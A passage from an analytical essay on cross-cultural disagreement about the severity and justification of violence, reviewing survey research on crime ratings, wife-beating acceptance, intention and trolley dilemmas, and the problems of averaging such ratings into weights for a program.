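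Some of this disagreement may come from careless ratings. A person who rates dozens of crimes in one sitting may give a number they would change a minute later, and Pease and colleagues cite a 1968 British study in which people were willing to revise their judgements substantially. Asking the same people to rate the list twice would help to separate unstable answers from real differences in values. Without this check, 0.54 probably overstates how much people disagree, whereas the correlations between group averages understate it.

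Another possibility, which Miethe raised in 1982, is that people agree on how severely the law treats an act, not on how bad it is. If so, mentioning the law in a survey's instructions could produce a false consensus. A test published in 1986 found that such wording did not greatly influence the ratings. But people can know roughly what the law is without a reminder, so their ratings could still reflect it. In New Zealand, ratings of crimes closely matched the average sentences that courts imposed. People may have learned their views from the courts, or the courts may share the public's values.

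Miethe argues that the kind of agreement that matters depends on how someone plans to use the ratings. Agreement on how crimes rank is probably enough to decide which ones police should pursue first, but turning ratings into penalties requires agreement on how serious each crime is. A program that adds up harms also needs this second kind of agreement, and the evidence for it across cultures is weak.

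### Harmful content online

Social media companies have to decide which posts to remove first, and they mostly apply one set of rules worldwide. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam about 66 types of content. Each person saw half of the types and stated how much they would fine someone for posting the content, and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. Facebook's research programme paid for the survey.

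Correlations between pairs of countries' rankings ranged from 0.63, for Egypt and Vietnam, to 0.89, for India and the Philippines. People agreed most at the two ends of the list. Content that harmed children or other vulnerable groups generally ranked high, and every country had at least one such type among its worst six. Clickbait came last or second to last in every country. But for 18 of the 66 types of content, the highest and lowest rankings were at least 33 places apart. The gap was 45 places for both sexualised content about minors and depictions of self-injury, and 39 for images of mutilated people.

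Violent content as a whole had a median rank of 23 in the United States and 27 in Brazil, but between 40 and 46 in the other six countries. The questions were about posting and removing content, so these ranks don't show that Egyptians or Filipinos care less about violence. A person can think that mutilating someone is among the worst things anyone can do and still see a reason to allow a photograph of it.

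Some of the changes in rank are also hard to interpret. Each type of content had only about 100 raters per country, and types in the middle of the list had similar scores, so a few unusual answers could move one of them many places. Scores for the most severe types were further apart.

To compare answers given in different currencies, Jiang and colleagues rescaled each person's answers to cover the same range. Severity then grew roughly exponentially from the bottom of each country's list to the top. In the fitted curves, the worst type of content was about 2.7 times as severe as the mildest in India and 7.5 times as severe in Vietnam. Because of the rescaling, this apparent disagreement about the level of severity may not be real. If Indian respondents disagreed more with one another about which content was worst, their averages would be closer together even if each of them saw large differences.

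The answer format had a large effect too. When Americans could enter any sum of money, child exploitation imagery scored almost 15 times as high as clickbait. When the same people rated how upsetting the content was on a five-point scale, the ratio was only 1.9. A comparison of countries should therefore use more than one format, as *Seriousness of Crime Cross-Culturally* (Evans and Scott, 1984) did with respondents from the United States and the Middle East.

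Schoenebeck, Batool and colleagues (2023), in *Online Harassment in Majority Contexts*, asked 3,993 people in 13 countries and a group of Caribbean islands to imagine being the target of four kinds of harassment. For each kind, people used only five-point scales to rate the threat to their psychological wellbeing, personal safety and family reputation, and whether they would consider it sexual harassment. Taking and sharing sexual photos of them without permission had the highest average (4.20), followed by malicious rumours (3.42), malicious messages from fake accounts (3.20) and insults (2.93). Counting sexual harassment as one of the four measures must have helped to put the photos first, but people in every country rated the photos as harmful.

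Judgements of insults and rumours varied more. People outside the United States rated them as more harmful than Americans did, especially to their family's reputation. The average rating for all four kinds of harassment was 2.79 in the United States and 3.98 in Colombia. Schoenebeck and colleagues warn against reading much into a comparison of two particular countries, because they recruited people in different ways and some populations may be more stoical when answering surveys. A general habit of choosing higher numbers would not easily explain the greater emphasis on family reputation, however, because it should raise the ratings for safety and wellbeing just as much.

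### Weights for disease and injury

Health researchers have spent far more than criminologists on testing whether one set of weights can be used worldwide. The Global Burden of Disease study gives each state of ill health a *disability weight*, from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss equivalent to death. The weights cover injuries as well as diseases and ignore who caused them, so they show how far people agree about bodily harm, regardless of whether anyone did wrong.

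A small group of health professionals set the original weights, which appeared in 1996. The forum post *Disability Weights* describes how they met in Geneva and agreed on weights for 22 conditions by discussing how many people with one condition would balance a given number with another. They then placed several hundred more by comparing them with those 22. Nine other groups of experts produced similar results on average, but critics objected that health professionals alone had chosen the numbers.

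For the 2010 edition, Salomon, Vos and colleagues instead surveyed 13,902 members of the public in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online (*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, 2012). Respondents read short descriptions of two people in different states of health and chose the healthier one. As in Thurstone's method, the researchers worked out the distance between two states from the share of people who chose each. Each survey's results correlated with the combined results at 0.9 or above, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. The old and new weights correlated at 0.70, so replacing the experts and the method made more difference than changing the country.

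Salomon and colleagues concluded that cultures differ much less about ill health than many people had supposed. They deliberately asked about health rather than welfare, which depends more on factors such as insurance and family support. If they are right, a designer has a better chance of finding shared weights for the injury in an assault than for the assault itself. However, each survey was compared with combined results that included it, which raises the correlations somewhat. According to *Review of disability weight studies*, Üstün and colleagues had already found significant differences between 14 countries in how people ranked most of the conditions they studied.

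Several later studies also found similar rankings but different numbers. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, a 2019 survey of 37,318 people, found a high correlation with the global weights, but 55 of the 226 comparable weights differed by more than a factor of two. *Disability weights for environmental noise-related health states*, which covered four European countries, also found a high correlation with the 2010 set but slightly lower weights, even though it used the same descriptions and valuation method.

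Some differences between countries aren't cultural. *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* gives complete hearing loss a weight of 0.669, about 20 times the 2010 global weight of 0.033. But the global weight itself rose more than sixfold, to 0.215, in the 2013 edition, and opinions of deafness are unlikely to have changed that much in three years. Sampling is also a problem, because few people in Asia took part in the surveys behind the global weights, as He, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can global or national disability weights represent provincial level?*. Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, surveyed a poor part of Cape Town because they doubted that the global weights necessarily represented people there.

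A program that compares injuries with deaths also needs a number for how close each injury is to death. The 2010 household surveys did not supply it, because respondents chose the healthier of two living people, which shows only how far apart two conditions are. Salomon and colleagues estimated the distance from death with separate questions comparing programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness. They put these questions only to some of the online respondents, many of whom they had reached through scientific journals, meetings and professional contacts. The villagers in Bangladesh and Tanzania helped to decide how bad injuries compare with mild ones, but were not asked how many injuries equal a death.

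## How far cultures disagree on when violence is justified

Rating how serious a crime is presupposes that the act is wrong, but many people do not think every beating is wrong. Sardinha and Nájera Catalán (2018), in *Attitudes towards domestic violence in 49 low- and middle-income countries*, report that about 83% of people in Timor-Leste say a husband is justified in beating his wife in at least one of five everyday situations, compared with about 3% in the Dominican Republic.

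An average severity score hides this kind of disagreement. Suppose two societies rate such a beating from 0 (not wrong) to 10. In the first, everyone considers it a minor wrong and gives it a 2. In the second, 80% of people give it a 0 because they think the husband was within his rights, and 20% give it a 10 because they think it a grave assault. Both societies average 2, so a program that used this number would treat the beating as a minor wrong in both, although nobody in the second society considers it one.

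### Wife-beating

The figures for Timor-Leste and the Dominican Republic come from the Demographic and Health Surveys, a long-running programme of national household surveys in low- and middle-income countries. Interviewers ask whether a husband is "justified in hitting or beating his wife" if she goes out without telling him, neglects the children, argues with him, refuses to have sex with him or burns the food. People can answer yes, no or don't know. *Improved child marriage laws and its association with changing attitudes* gives the full wording and reports that no more than 3% of respondents in the surveys it used answered "don't know" to any of the five questions. Researchers usually count a person as accepting wife-beating if they answer yes to at least one.

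Sardinha and Nájera Catalán used the latest survey from each of 49 countries, with about 1.17 million respondents in all. For some of those countries, the table shows the percentage of women and men who said yes at least once.

| Country | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Dominican Republic | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Ukraine | 3.6 | 11.1 |
| Malawi | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| India | 47.2 | 41.8 |
| Rwanda | 56.2 | 24.7 |
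| Timor-Leste | 86.2 | 80.8 |
| Guinea | 92.1 | 66.2 |
| Average of 49 countries | 41.1 | 31.7 |

Acceptance differs between Malawi and Guinea even though both are in sub-Saharan Africa, so a designer who lacked data for a country could not safely use its region's average. The designer could not rely on national law either, because countries with an explicit law against domestic violence did not have significantly lower acceptance than countries without one.

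Women were more likely than men to justify a beating in 36 of the 49 countries. Sardinha and Nájera Catalán describe women in Guinea as almost six times more likely than men to do so, but this figure is an odds ratio. In Guinea, 92% of women and 66% of men justified a beating, a difference of a factor of 1.4.

The answers also depend on what the wife has done. In 30 countries of sub-Saharan Africa, *Gender differences in the acceptance of wife-beating* found that 32.2% of women and 15.9% of men accepted a beating for neglecting the children. For burning the food, the figures were 16% and 5.3%. The standard list of reasons leaves out infidelity, which other research has found to be the most widely accepted one in many places. India's survey asks about infidelity and disrespect to in-laws, according to *Men's attitude towards wife-beating*. Anyone who says yes to at least one reason is counted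 as accepting wife-beating, so adding reasons can raise the total but never lower it.

It is less clear what people mean when they answer that wife-beating is justified. *Inside the Kin Network* (2026), a paper on Pakistan, describes a 2013 experiment in rural Bangladesh that varied what the wife had done. When the description made clear that she had not meant to do wrong, only 9% of women justified violence under any circumstances. The usual question does not specify whether she burned the food by accident, so people who say yes may be picturing a deliberate act. In follow-up interviews, some women who had answered that wife-beating was "justified" turned out to oppose it personally, and may have been describing the rule they lived under. Our World in Data similarly warns, alongside its version of the figures, that agreement does not necessarily mean approval.

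A designer who took the figure for Guinean women at face value might conclude that wives there consent to being beaten, but the survey did not ask them that. The figure is also only an approximate measure of the local rule. *Attitudes towards Intimate Partner Violence against Women among Women and Men* reports 90.2% acceptance among Afghan women, based on a separate set of household surveys that used five situations, while Sardinha and Nájera Catalán report 80.2%. But an error of this size could not close the gap between Guinea and the Dominican Republic.

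Acceptance of intimate partner violence has fallen quickly in most countries surveyed. Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2026), in *Trends in the acceptability and prevalence of intimate partner violence*, compared the first and last surveys in each country between 1999 and 2024. Acceptance fell among women in 44 of 47 countries and among men in 33 of 37, by an average of about 1.3 percentage points a year for both. At that rate, a country that started at 40% would reach 14% in twenty years. Bergenfeld, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Global trends in men's and women's acceptance of intimate partner violence, 1999–2022*, used a larger set of surveys from 83 countries and found declines in the same proportions of countries. The decline has slowed, though, from 1.82 points a year before 2010 to 0.91 after 2011 in 21 countries with a long record.

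People may simply have learned what to tell an interviewer, and Vartanova and colleagues accept that their data can't separate a decline in public acceptance of violence from a change in private belief. However, women reported less physical violence by partners in 24 of 33 countries, and reported violence tended to fall faster where acceptance fell faster. The correlation was modest (0.35), and with only 32 countries its margin of error just reaches zero. Reported violence is also an imperfect measure, because growing stigma can make victims either more or less willing to speak.

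Rich countries once made the same exception for husbands. It took until the late 1870s for most American states to end a husband's right to discipline his wife physically, and the United Kingdom ended it in 1878.

### Children, politics and the 1-to-10 scale

The World Values Survey, an international research programme that began in 1981, also covers rich countries. Its interviewers ask people to rate actions from 1, "never justifiable", to 10, "always justifiable". The actions in the seventh wave (2017 to 2022) include a man beating his wife, parents beating their children, violence in general, and terrorism for political, ideological or religious ends.

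The World Values Survey (2024) asked people to rate wife-beating on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). In the United States, 2,255 of the 2,596 people in the sample chose 1. Another 315, or 12%, chose a higher number, including 23 who chose 10. *Correlates of attitudes toward wife beating among married/partnered individuals in Lao PDR* cites a 2023 United Nations Development Programme finding that 25% of people internationally believe wife-beating can be justified.

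The American 12% can't be compared with Malawi's 13%, because an American who circles 2 on an abstract scale has not said that a man may beat his wife for arguing, and 109 of the 315 circled 2. Some researchers nevertheless count any answer above 1 as accepting the violence. *Religious Competition, Cultural Change, and Domestic Violence* (2023), a study of Colombia, does so in one version of its analysis, so a 2 and a 10 have the same effect.

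An average has the opposite fault. The American answers average about 1.4, which suggests near-unanimity and hides the 23 people who chose 10. Our World in Data's *Is terrorism justifiable as a political, ideological, or religious mean?* publishes each country's average score for the terrorism item. Anyone using the item needs the full distribution, because an average can't show whether a country has a minority that always accepts terrorism.

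The word "beating" makes the item on children hard to interpret. Begum, who studied the answers from about 59 countries, cites international research in which 80–90% of children had been physically punished at home. Many parents who smack a child would presumably not call it beating, and could sincerely answer "never justifiable". Views of smacking have also changed within a single country. *Mapping the domain of human-on-human violence*, a table that sorts kinds of violence by legality and social approval, lists spanking as generally approved or tolerated in the United States before 1960 and as disputed there after 1980. For Sweden after 1980, it lists spanking next to assault, among illegal and condemned acts. The entries are one author's estimates and need checking, since the table also lists boxing in Europe as illegal, although English law allows it.

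In an American survey, *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, fewer than 4% of people in any party group thought political violence "in general" was usually or always justified. A 2016 Chilean survey asked about particular cases and found more support, which varied by class. *The influence of Political trust on the acceptance of Violence* (2025) reports that people from higher social classes were more supportive of police violence against protesters, middle-class people were more likely to endorse lynchings, and people from lower classes were more likely to justify student riots. A single Chilean number for "political violence" would hide these disagreements about whose violence was acceptable.

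### Accidents and excuses

The wife who burned the food by accident raises the more general question of whether people everywhere judge accidents less harshly than deliberate acts. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested this in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in western Ukraine.

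In the first experiment, 322 people each heard four short stories about a man who struck someone, poisoned a well, took another person's bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions he acted on purpose or had a motive, while in others he acted by accident or had a reason to avoid the act. Listeners rated how bad the act was, whether he deserved punishment and what it would do to his reputation, each on a five-point scale.

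Overall, intention multiplied the odds of a harsher judgement by about five. If half the listeners condemned an accident to at least a given degree, about 83% would condemn the deliberate act at least that much. The factor ranged from 1.5 for the food taboo to 20 for theft, and was 7 for poisoning. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Intention made no significant difference overall among the Himba, herders in Namibia, or on Yasawa Island in Fiji. In those two societies and among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, people judged a man who poisoned a well by mistake as harshly, or nearly as harshly, as one who did it on purpose.

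The second experiment kept to one act, a man striking another, and gave him different excuses:

- He was defending himself against an attacker.
- He needed to get past the other man to a bucket to put out a fire.
- He had a history of mental illness.
- He thought he was breaking up a fight, but the two men were only playing.
- He believed that hitting a weak person to toughen him up was praiseworthy, although his community did not.

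Self-defence and the fire made judgements much less harsh in almost every society, often bringing them to neutral. In Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, listeners thought self-defence was good. Mental illness and the mistaken rescue excused a great deal in those two places but nothing in some others, such as Yasawa. The attacker's sincere moral belief did not excuse him in any society.

In Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that ideas such as "bad", "punishment" and "on purpose" may not match closely enough across languages to compare numerically. He suspected that the Yasawans, who gave all the acts in the first experiment similarly mild ratings, had thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. The theft story also took place among strangers, while nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone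 else. Clark Barrett replied that differences in interpretation might explain some, much or all of the variation, and that his team had chosen comparability over depth.

That large concession makes the exact size of each society's effect doubtful. But Sperber's suspicion can't explain all of the Yasawans' answers, because they didn't judge every story the same way: they excused self-defence and the fire in the second experiment. The shared excuses are the more reliable result, since confusion about the task would be unlikely to produce the same two excuses in ten languages.

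Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, argue that how much intention matters depends more on the act and the purpose of the judgement than on the culture as a whole. In one archive of ethnographies, 16 of the 38 societies with relevant information had some rule of strict liability, usually for homicide, under which a killer's family owes the same for an accident as for a murder. Yet many of these rules exist to compensate the victim's family, and the same society may distinguish between accident and malice in other cases. In Madagascar, villagers hold that incest brings crop failure and death whether or not the couple knew they were related, but they treat a neighbour who breaks a bucket by accident quite differently from one who does it on purpose. Barrett and Saxe also report evidence of collective guilt in 45 of 71 societies,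 where relatives who knew nothing of an offence may be held responsible for it. In a scheme with one weight for "killing", it would have to be clear whether the weight measures blame or the compensation owed.

### Distance and authority

People may also judge the same act differently depending on where it happened and who approved of it. For *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015), Fessler, Barrett and colleagues read seven stories to 237 adults in five small-scale societies, in Storozhnitsa and in urban California. In three of the stories, a man battered his wife without provocation, injured a friend who had hurt him by accident, or raped a woman he did not know. The other four were about theft, cheating, slander and bribing a witness. People rated each act, then rated it again supposing that a local authority had called it "not bad", that it had happened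 long ago, or that it had happened far away in another society.

On average, 95% of people initially rated the acts as bad or extremely bad. People in all seven societies judged the acts less harshly if they had happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval also made judgements less harsh in four societies, and the other three showed a weaker trend in the same direction. The Ukrainian villagers' judgements shifted most and the Yasawans' least, with the Californians' in between. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* later found roughly equal effects in Seoul and Los Angeles.

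Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa objected that most participants had not changed their ratings, and that only a minority had gone from calling an act wrong to calling it acceptable. They thought the data instead supported the view that people apply moral rules universally. Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, replied that they had predicted weaker condemnation, not approval. Among people who did change, those who became more lenient outnumbered those who became harsher by more than four to one for authority, nine to one for time and eleven to one for distance. The effect remained in six of the seven societies when the team reduced the ratings to bad or not bad, as the critics preferred.

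Both sides can be right, because the average shifts if a minority change their judgements in the same direction, even when most people don't change theirs. *Folk Moral Objectivism* supports the critics' view of the majority. It found that people who see a harm as unjust mostly regard it as wrong everywhere. The design may also have encouraged some of the changes. Everyone heard the three new circumstances in the same order, and people who are asked a question again with one detail altered may take the hint that the detail should matter. Still, the designer of a scheme should expect raters to judge a beating in a distant country somewhat less harshly than the same beating in their own street.

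### One death to save five

Versions of the trolley problem, which the designer of the conscience formula used as a test, keep the number of deaths the same but change how they come about. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) put three versions to 70,000 website visitors. In Switch, the usual version, a man can divert the trolley away from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and they survive only because the one person's body stops the trolley. In Footbridge, the man has to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path to save the five.

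On average across countries, 81% of people chose to sacrifice one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the percentages varied, most widely for Footbridge. A scheme that counts only deaths would therefore miss a distinction that people in every country made. The designer, who answered that nobody should touch the switch, disagrees with most of these visitors.

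People endorsed the sacrifice more often in countries where it is easy to make new friends and leave old ones, a trait psychologists call relational mobility. Across the 23 countries with data, the correlations were between 0.56 and 0.67. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy, which is a bigger problem where friends are hard to replace. This explanation is plausible, but most of the effect came from a few Asian countries, while the evidence that such people seem less trustworthy comes from the West.

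In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Awad's team published the results in 2018, drawing on about 40 million decisions. People in most countries preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied. The preference for the young was weaker in many Asian countries, and people from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions gave less weight to whether a pedestrian was crossing illegally.

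Who made these decisions matters because other researchers have built a voting rule from them. Of the roughly 20,000 trolley participants who described themselves, three-quarters were men, three-quarters were under 32 and 73% had been to college. They leaned to the left and were not very religious. All participants needed an internet connection and an interest in the puzzle, which excludes most of the people Barrett's team interviewed. Including those people would not necessarily lower acceptance of sacrificing one person to save several, since *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance in a community of small farmers in Nicaragua.

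### Violence that feels like a duty

*Virtuous Violence* (2014), by the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai, offers a general explanation for much of this disagreement. Fiske and Rai argue that most people who commit violence feel that it is morally right, or even required. By "moral" they mean what the attacker and the attacker's group feel to be obligatory, whatever outsiders think. On their account, people use violence to create, protect or repair relationships, and the kind of relationship determines what they feel they must do. In a hierarchy, a father may feel he must beat a disobedient son. Between equals, an injury calls for an equal injury. A group that sees itself as one body avenges an attack on any member and may kill a member who has disgraced it. Where people weigh losses against gains, a commander may accept some civilian deaths for a large enough gain.

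Fiske and Rai gathered evidence from history, ethnography and studies of offenders on practices including feuds, initiation rites, honour killing, torture and war. The household surveys fit their account well, because a husband could regard each of the five situations as a breach of his wife's duty to him, and none involves a physical threat. Collective guilt fits too, because it makes sense only if the injury is to a relationship between families.

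The evidence that most violence is morally motivated is much weaker. Examples from many cultures show how varied morally motivated violence is, but finding its share of all violence would require a representative sample of violent acts and the motive for each. Motives are hard to establish, since a man who hit his wife in a temper has good reason to say afterwards that she deserved it. Fiske and Rai's definition adds to the difficulty, because if any anger about how another person has behaved counts as moral, nearly all attacks will qualify.

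They allow for exceptions, such as violence purely for gain, and an experiment supports distinguishing this from moral violence. In 2017, Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham found that portraying victims as less than human made people more willing to harm them for money, but no more willing to harm them for moral reasons. This would be expected if people who punish want the victim to understand and suffer. The experiment does not show which motive is more common outside the laboratory.

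The American survey on party affiliation also gives some reason for doubt. At least 80% of respondents said that violence to answer an insult or get respect was never justified, though these are central examples of violence to repair a relationship. But the people who commit such violence may come from the other 20%, or may feel differently during a quarrel. Even if Fiske and Rai are right about how attackers feel, that feeling would not settle what a program should excuse. The man in Barrett's story who thought it praiseworthy to toughen up the weak had such a conviction, and no society accepted it.

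### What a severity number leaves out

Suppose a scheme contains the entry "punch: 4". To apply it as people in these studies would, a program needs data on the relationship between the two people, since many respondents would allow a husband what they would not allow a stranger. It also needs their roles, because police officers and boxers have permissions that others lack, the provocation, such as a knife or a burnt meal, and whether a court, a parent or an elder approved the punch. If each of these four factors has only four possible values, one punch has 256 versions, or 512 if the program also separates deliberate blows from accidents. Hardly any of these versions have survey data, and the household surveys cover one relationship and five provocations.

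These details can't all be treated as discounts on the 4. A discount can reduce the number to zero, which fits how most of the ten societies judged self-defence. But listeners in Los Angeles thought self-defence was good, so their entry would need the opposite sign. Serramia and colleagues' format allows this because it runs from −1 to 1.

The scheme should also record the victim's injury and the verdict on the attacker as separate numbers. A woman whose husband beats her for burning the food is injured just as much in Guinea as in the Dominican Republic. If the program multiplied her injury by zero because most of her neighbours considered the beating justified, it would leave her out when it added up harms. Whoever sets the number for the verdict must still decide how much the approval of 92% of Guinean women should count, if at all, against the 8% who did not approve.

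## What "normal human judgement" means, and how many judgements become one

A designer who wants a program to follow normal human judgement has to say whether that includes the view of most women in Guinea that a husband may sometimes beat his wife. A judgement may be normal because most people make it, because a healthy and competent person makes it, or because it is the proper one to make. The women's view is common in Guinea, and there is no reason to doubt that they are competent adults. It is proper only if the beating really is justified, which is what the designer wanted to find out.

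### People mix the average with the ideal

Asking people what is normal does not show which sense of the word they mean. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) asked 92 people online about 20 activities and events. About a third guessed the average amount of each, a third gave the ideal amount, and the rest gave the normal amount. The table shows the mean answers for five of the items.

| Item | Average | Ideal | Normal |
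|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Lies told in a week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Students who cheat on an exam (%) | 34.6 | 3.5 | 16.0 |
| International conflicts in a decade | 19.3 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Middle-school students bullied (%) | 27.6 | 2.3 | 27.3 |

For 14 of the 20 items, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal. Of the two items closest to violence, people put the normal number of international conflicts far below the average, but the normal level of bullying almost at the average. Each figure comes from only about 30 answers, so the contrast may be partly chance. Still, if a rater calls a slap "normal", a designer can't tell whether the rater is partly approving of it.

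Another of their experiments shows that the ideal influences the answer. Bear and Knobe showed 302 people pictures of 100 specimens of an invented hunting tool, each with a grade for how well it worked. They varied which lengths were common and which earned the best grades. People then adjusted a picture to show either a normal tool or an average one. The "normal" tool shifted towards both the common lengths and the best length, but the "average" tool did not shift towards the best length, so people could keep the ideal out of their answer when asked for an average.

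People seldom separate what is common from what is good unless prompted, according to Bear and Knobe's newspaper article *Caught in the normalisation trap*. In *The Average Isn't Normal*, Knobe (2022) argues that people ordinarily use a notion of the normal that includes values, and that scientists' frequent use of the bare average is what needs explaining. A survey about violence should therefore avoid the word "normal". It can ask how many husbands slap their wives and, separately, how bad it is to do so.

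### Whose ratings to accept

In a society where most people approve of beating, a designer who defines "normal" statistically will record approval as the normal judgement and treat dissenters as outliers. Defining "normal" as competent doesn't resolve this, because healthy adults hold both views. The designer needs a moral argument to reject either view as improper, and would then have little need for the raters.

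Lacking empathy is unusual, and many people would call it unhealthy. But a rater who feels nothing for a victim may still know that a stabbing is worse than a shove, and might misjudge mainly harms such as humiliation. A designer can check whether raters understand the task without requiring them to have the right feelings, for example by seeing whether they rate a stabbing as worse when the wound is deeper.

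A pacifist who rates self-defence as a grave wrong will also be an outlier in most places, because participants in almost all of the ten societies that Barrett's team studied excused it. Yet the pacifist is competent and may have thought more about violence than the other raters. A rule that discards extreme answers would discard the pacifist's along with the answer of someone who thinks stabbing is trivial.

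A conviction shows that someone broke the law, not that they misjudged how serious the offence was. Velez-Diaz and Megargee (1971), in *An Investigation of Differences in Value Judgments Between Youthful Offenders and Non-Offenders*, asked 83 young inmates in San Juan, Puerto Rico, and 92 students at a nearby vocational school to rate the 141 Philadelphia offences from 1 to 11. The groups' average ratings differed significantly for 10 offences, when chance alone would produce about seven. The inmates disagreed among themselves no more than the students did. The two groups' averages correlated at 0.98 for the 21 offences that everyone rated and at 0.84 for the whole list.

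The test was weak for the other 120 offences because only 13 to 16 people in each group rated each one, so a difference usually had to reach nearly two points to count as significant. Two of the ten differences concerned rape, and they went in opposite directions. The students gave 9.2 to a rape with a beating and the inmates gave 6.4, but for a rape without other injury the students gave 5.1 and the inmates 7.7. Velez-Diaz and Megargee attribute the differences to chance, which is reasonable, but the study can't rule out real disagreement about grave acts.

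The New Jersey inmates Robert Figlio studied also ranked offences much as university students did, but agreed less about how far apart the offences were. So excluding offenders would probably change a ranking very little, but it might change the weights.

### The argument for averaging

If there is no good test for a normal rater, a designer might include everybody and take the average. The argument for this assumes that people share a core of moral judgement about violence, that most of them perceive it with some mistakes, and that the mistakes differ enough from person to person for averaging to remove them. On this last point, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) quotes an earlier paper in which Vincent Conitzer and colleagues suggest that "idiosyncratic moral mistakes made by individual humans are washed out in the aggregate".

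There is good evidence that people share some moral judgements about violence, but these are limited. Raters in eight countries ranked killing as the most serious crime, and some excuses are accepted almost everywhere. In an earlier analysis of the Baltimore ratings, Miethe found that the type of harm, whether the act was intentional and whether the victim seemed to consent explained over 71% of the variation in average seriousness. So people may largely agree about which crimes are gravest and which facts matter. But a designer can't work out from this how many beatings equal a killing, and people disagree about husbands who hit their wives.

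It is less clear that most individuals perceive the core. For violent crimes, the correlation between individual Baltimore residents' ratings and the average ranged from 0.93 down to −0.33, so at least one person tended somewhat to give higher ratings to crimes that the group rated lower. The word "perceive" also implies that there is a correct answer, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one. If there isn't, the raters are stating preferences, and their average is a compromise that a designer would have to defend as fair rather than accurate.

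Averaging removes random error but not a bias that everyone shares. Suppose the right score for an act is 40, but a shared prejudice lowers everyone's answer by 15. Individual answers then scatter around 25, with a standard deviation of 20. For *n* raters, the random error in the mean is typically about 20/√n, which is 2 for 100 raters and 0.2 for 10,000. As the survey grows, the mean settles closer to 25, not 40. The Swedish judges agreed closely about murder, yet their estimate was far above the average sentence, so they may have shared a bias of this kind.

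A bias that raters only partly share is nearly as damaging. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, and individual errors have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the mean is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ at only 0.1, the mean of a million raters is no more accurate than the mean of ten independent ones.

Raters also stop being independent when they see one another's answers. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 people to judge everyday dilemmas from an internet forum, such as family disputes. Some then saw what share of forum users agreed with them, but none of the users' arguments. They changed their verdict or lost confidence in 15.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% in a group that learned nothing about other people's views. People may hold firmer opinions about stabbing than about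 family disputes, but collecting ratings privately would still be sensible.

Averaging also treats errors and honest disagreements alike. If one person rates a slap 2 because they misread the question, and another rates it 2 because they believe slaps are trivial, both ratings affect the mean equally.

### Ten people rate a slap

Suppose that ten people rate a husband slapping his wife on a scale where stealing a bicycle is 10. Six say 2 and four say 50. There are three common ways to combine their answers:

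- Mean: (6 × 2 + 4 × 50) / 10 = 21.2
- Geometric mean: (2⁶ × 50⁴)^(1/10) ≈ 7.2
- Median: 2

The slap is about twice as serious as the theft under the mean, somewhat less serious under the geometric mean, and a fifth as serious under the median. A program that could prevent only one of the acts would therefore prevent the slap if its designer had chosen the mean, and the theft under either of the other two. None of the ten people thinks that the slap deserves 21.2 (the mean) or 7.2 (the geometric mean).

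The three rules also react differently when one person changes an answer. If one of the four says 500 instead of 50, the mean triples to 66.2 and the geometric mean rises to 9.1. If one of the six says 0 because he thinks the slap was justified, the mean hardly changes but the geometric mean falls to 0. The median stays at 2 in both cases, but it jumps when the narrow majority is lost, to 26 if one of the six switches to 50 and to 50 if two of them do.

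A researcher who suspects that the highest answers are careless has reason to prefer the median or the geometric mean, which give those answers less influence. But reducing their influence is hard to justify if the four people who said 50 are the only ones who have ever been slapped by a husband.

### Counting people or countries

A designer who combines ratings from several countries must also decide whether to weight countries or people equally. In the household surveys, 47.2% of women in India and 2.4% in the Dominican Republic accepted wife-beating in at least one situation. Weighting the two countries equally gives an average of 24.8%. India has over 100 times as many people, so weighting each woman equally gives nearly 47%.

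This choice can also determine whether an act counts as worse than theft. Suppose everyone in a country of 90 million people gives the slap a 2, and everyone in two countries of 5 million each gives it a 50. If the designer weights every person equally, the mean is 6.8 and the median is 2. If the designer weights every country equally, the mean is 34 and the median is 50.

Counting each person equally lets a few large populations set the weight for everyone, but counting each country equally gives a woman in the Dominican Republic over 100 times as much influence as a woman in India. An open website usually counts whoever visits instead, and the visitors to the trolley-problem website who described themselves were mostly young men.

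### What Arrow and Sen showed

Since the numbers cause so much trouble, a designer might collect only rankings, which Pease's team thought the least contentious way to compare countries. But rankings can be hard to combine too. Suppose that three people rank a slap, a threat with a knife and locking someone in a room, starting with the worst:

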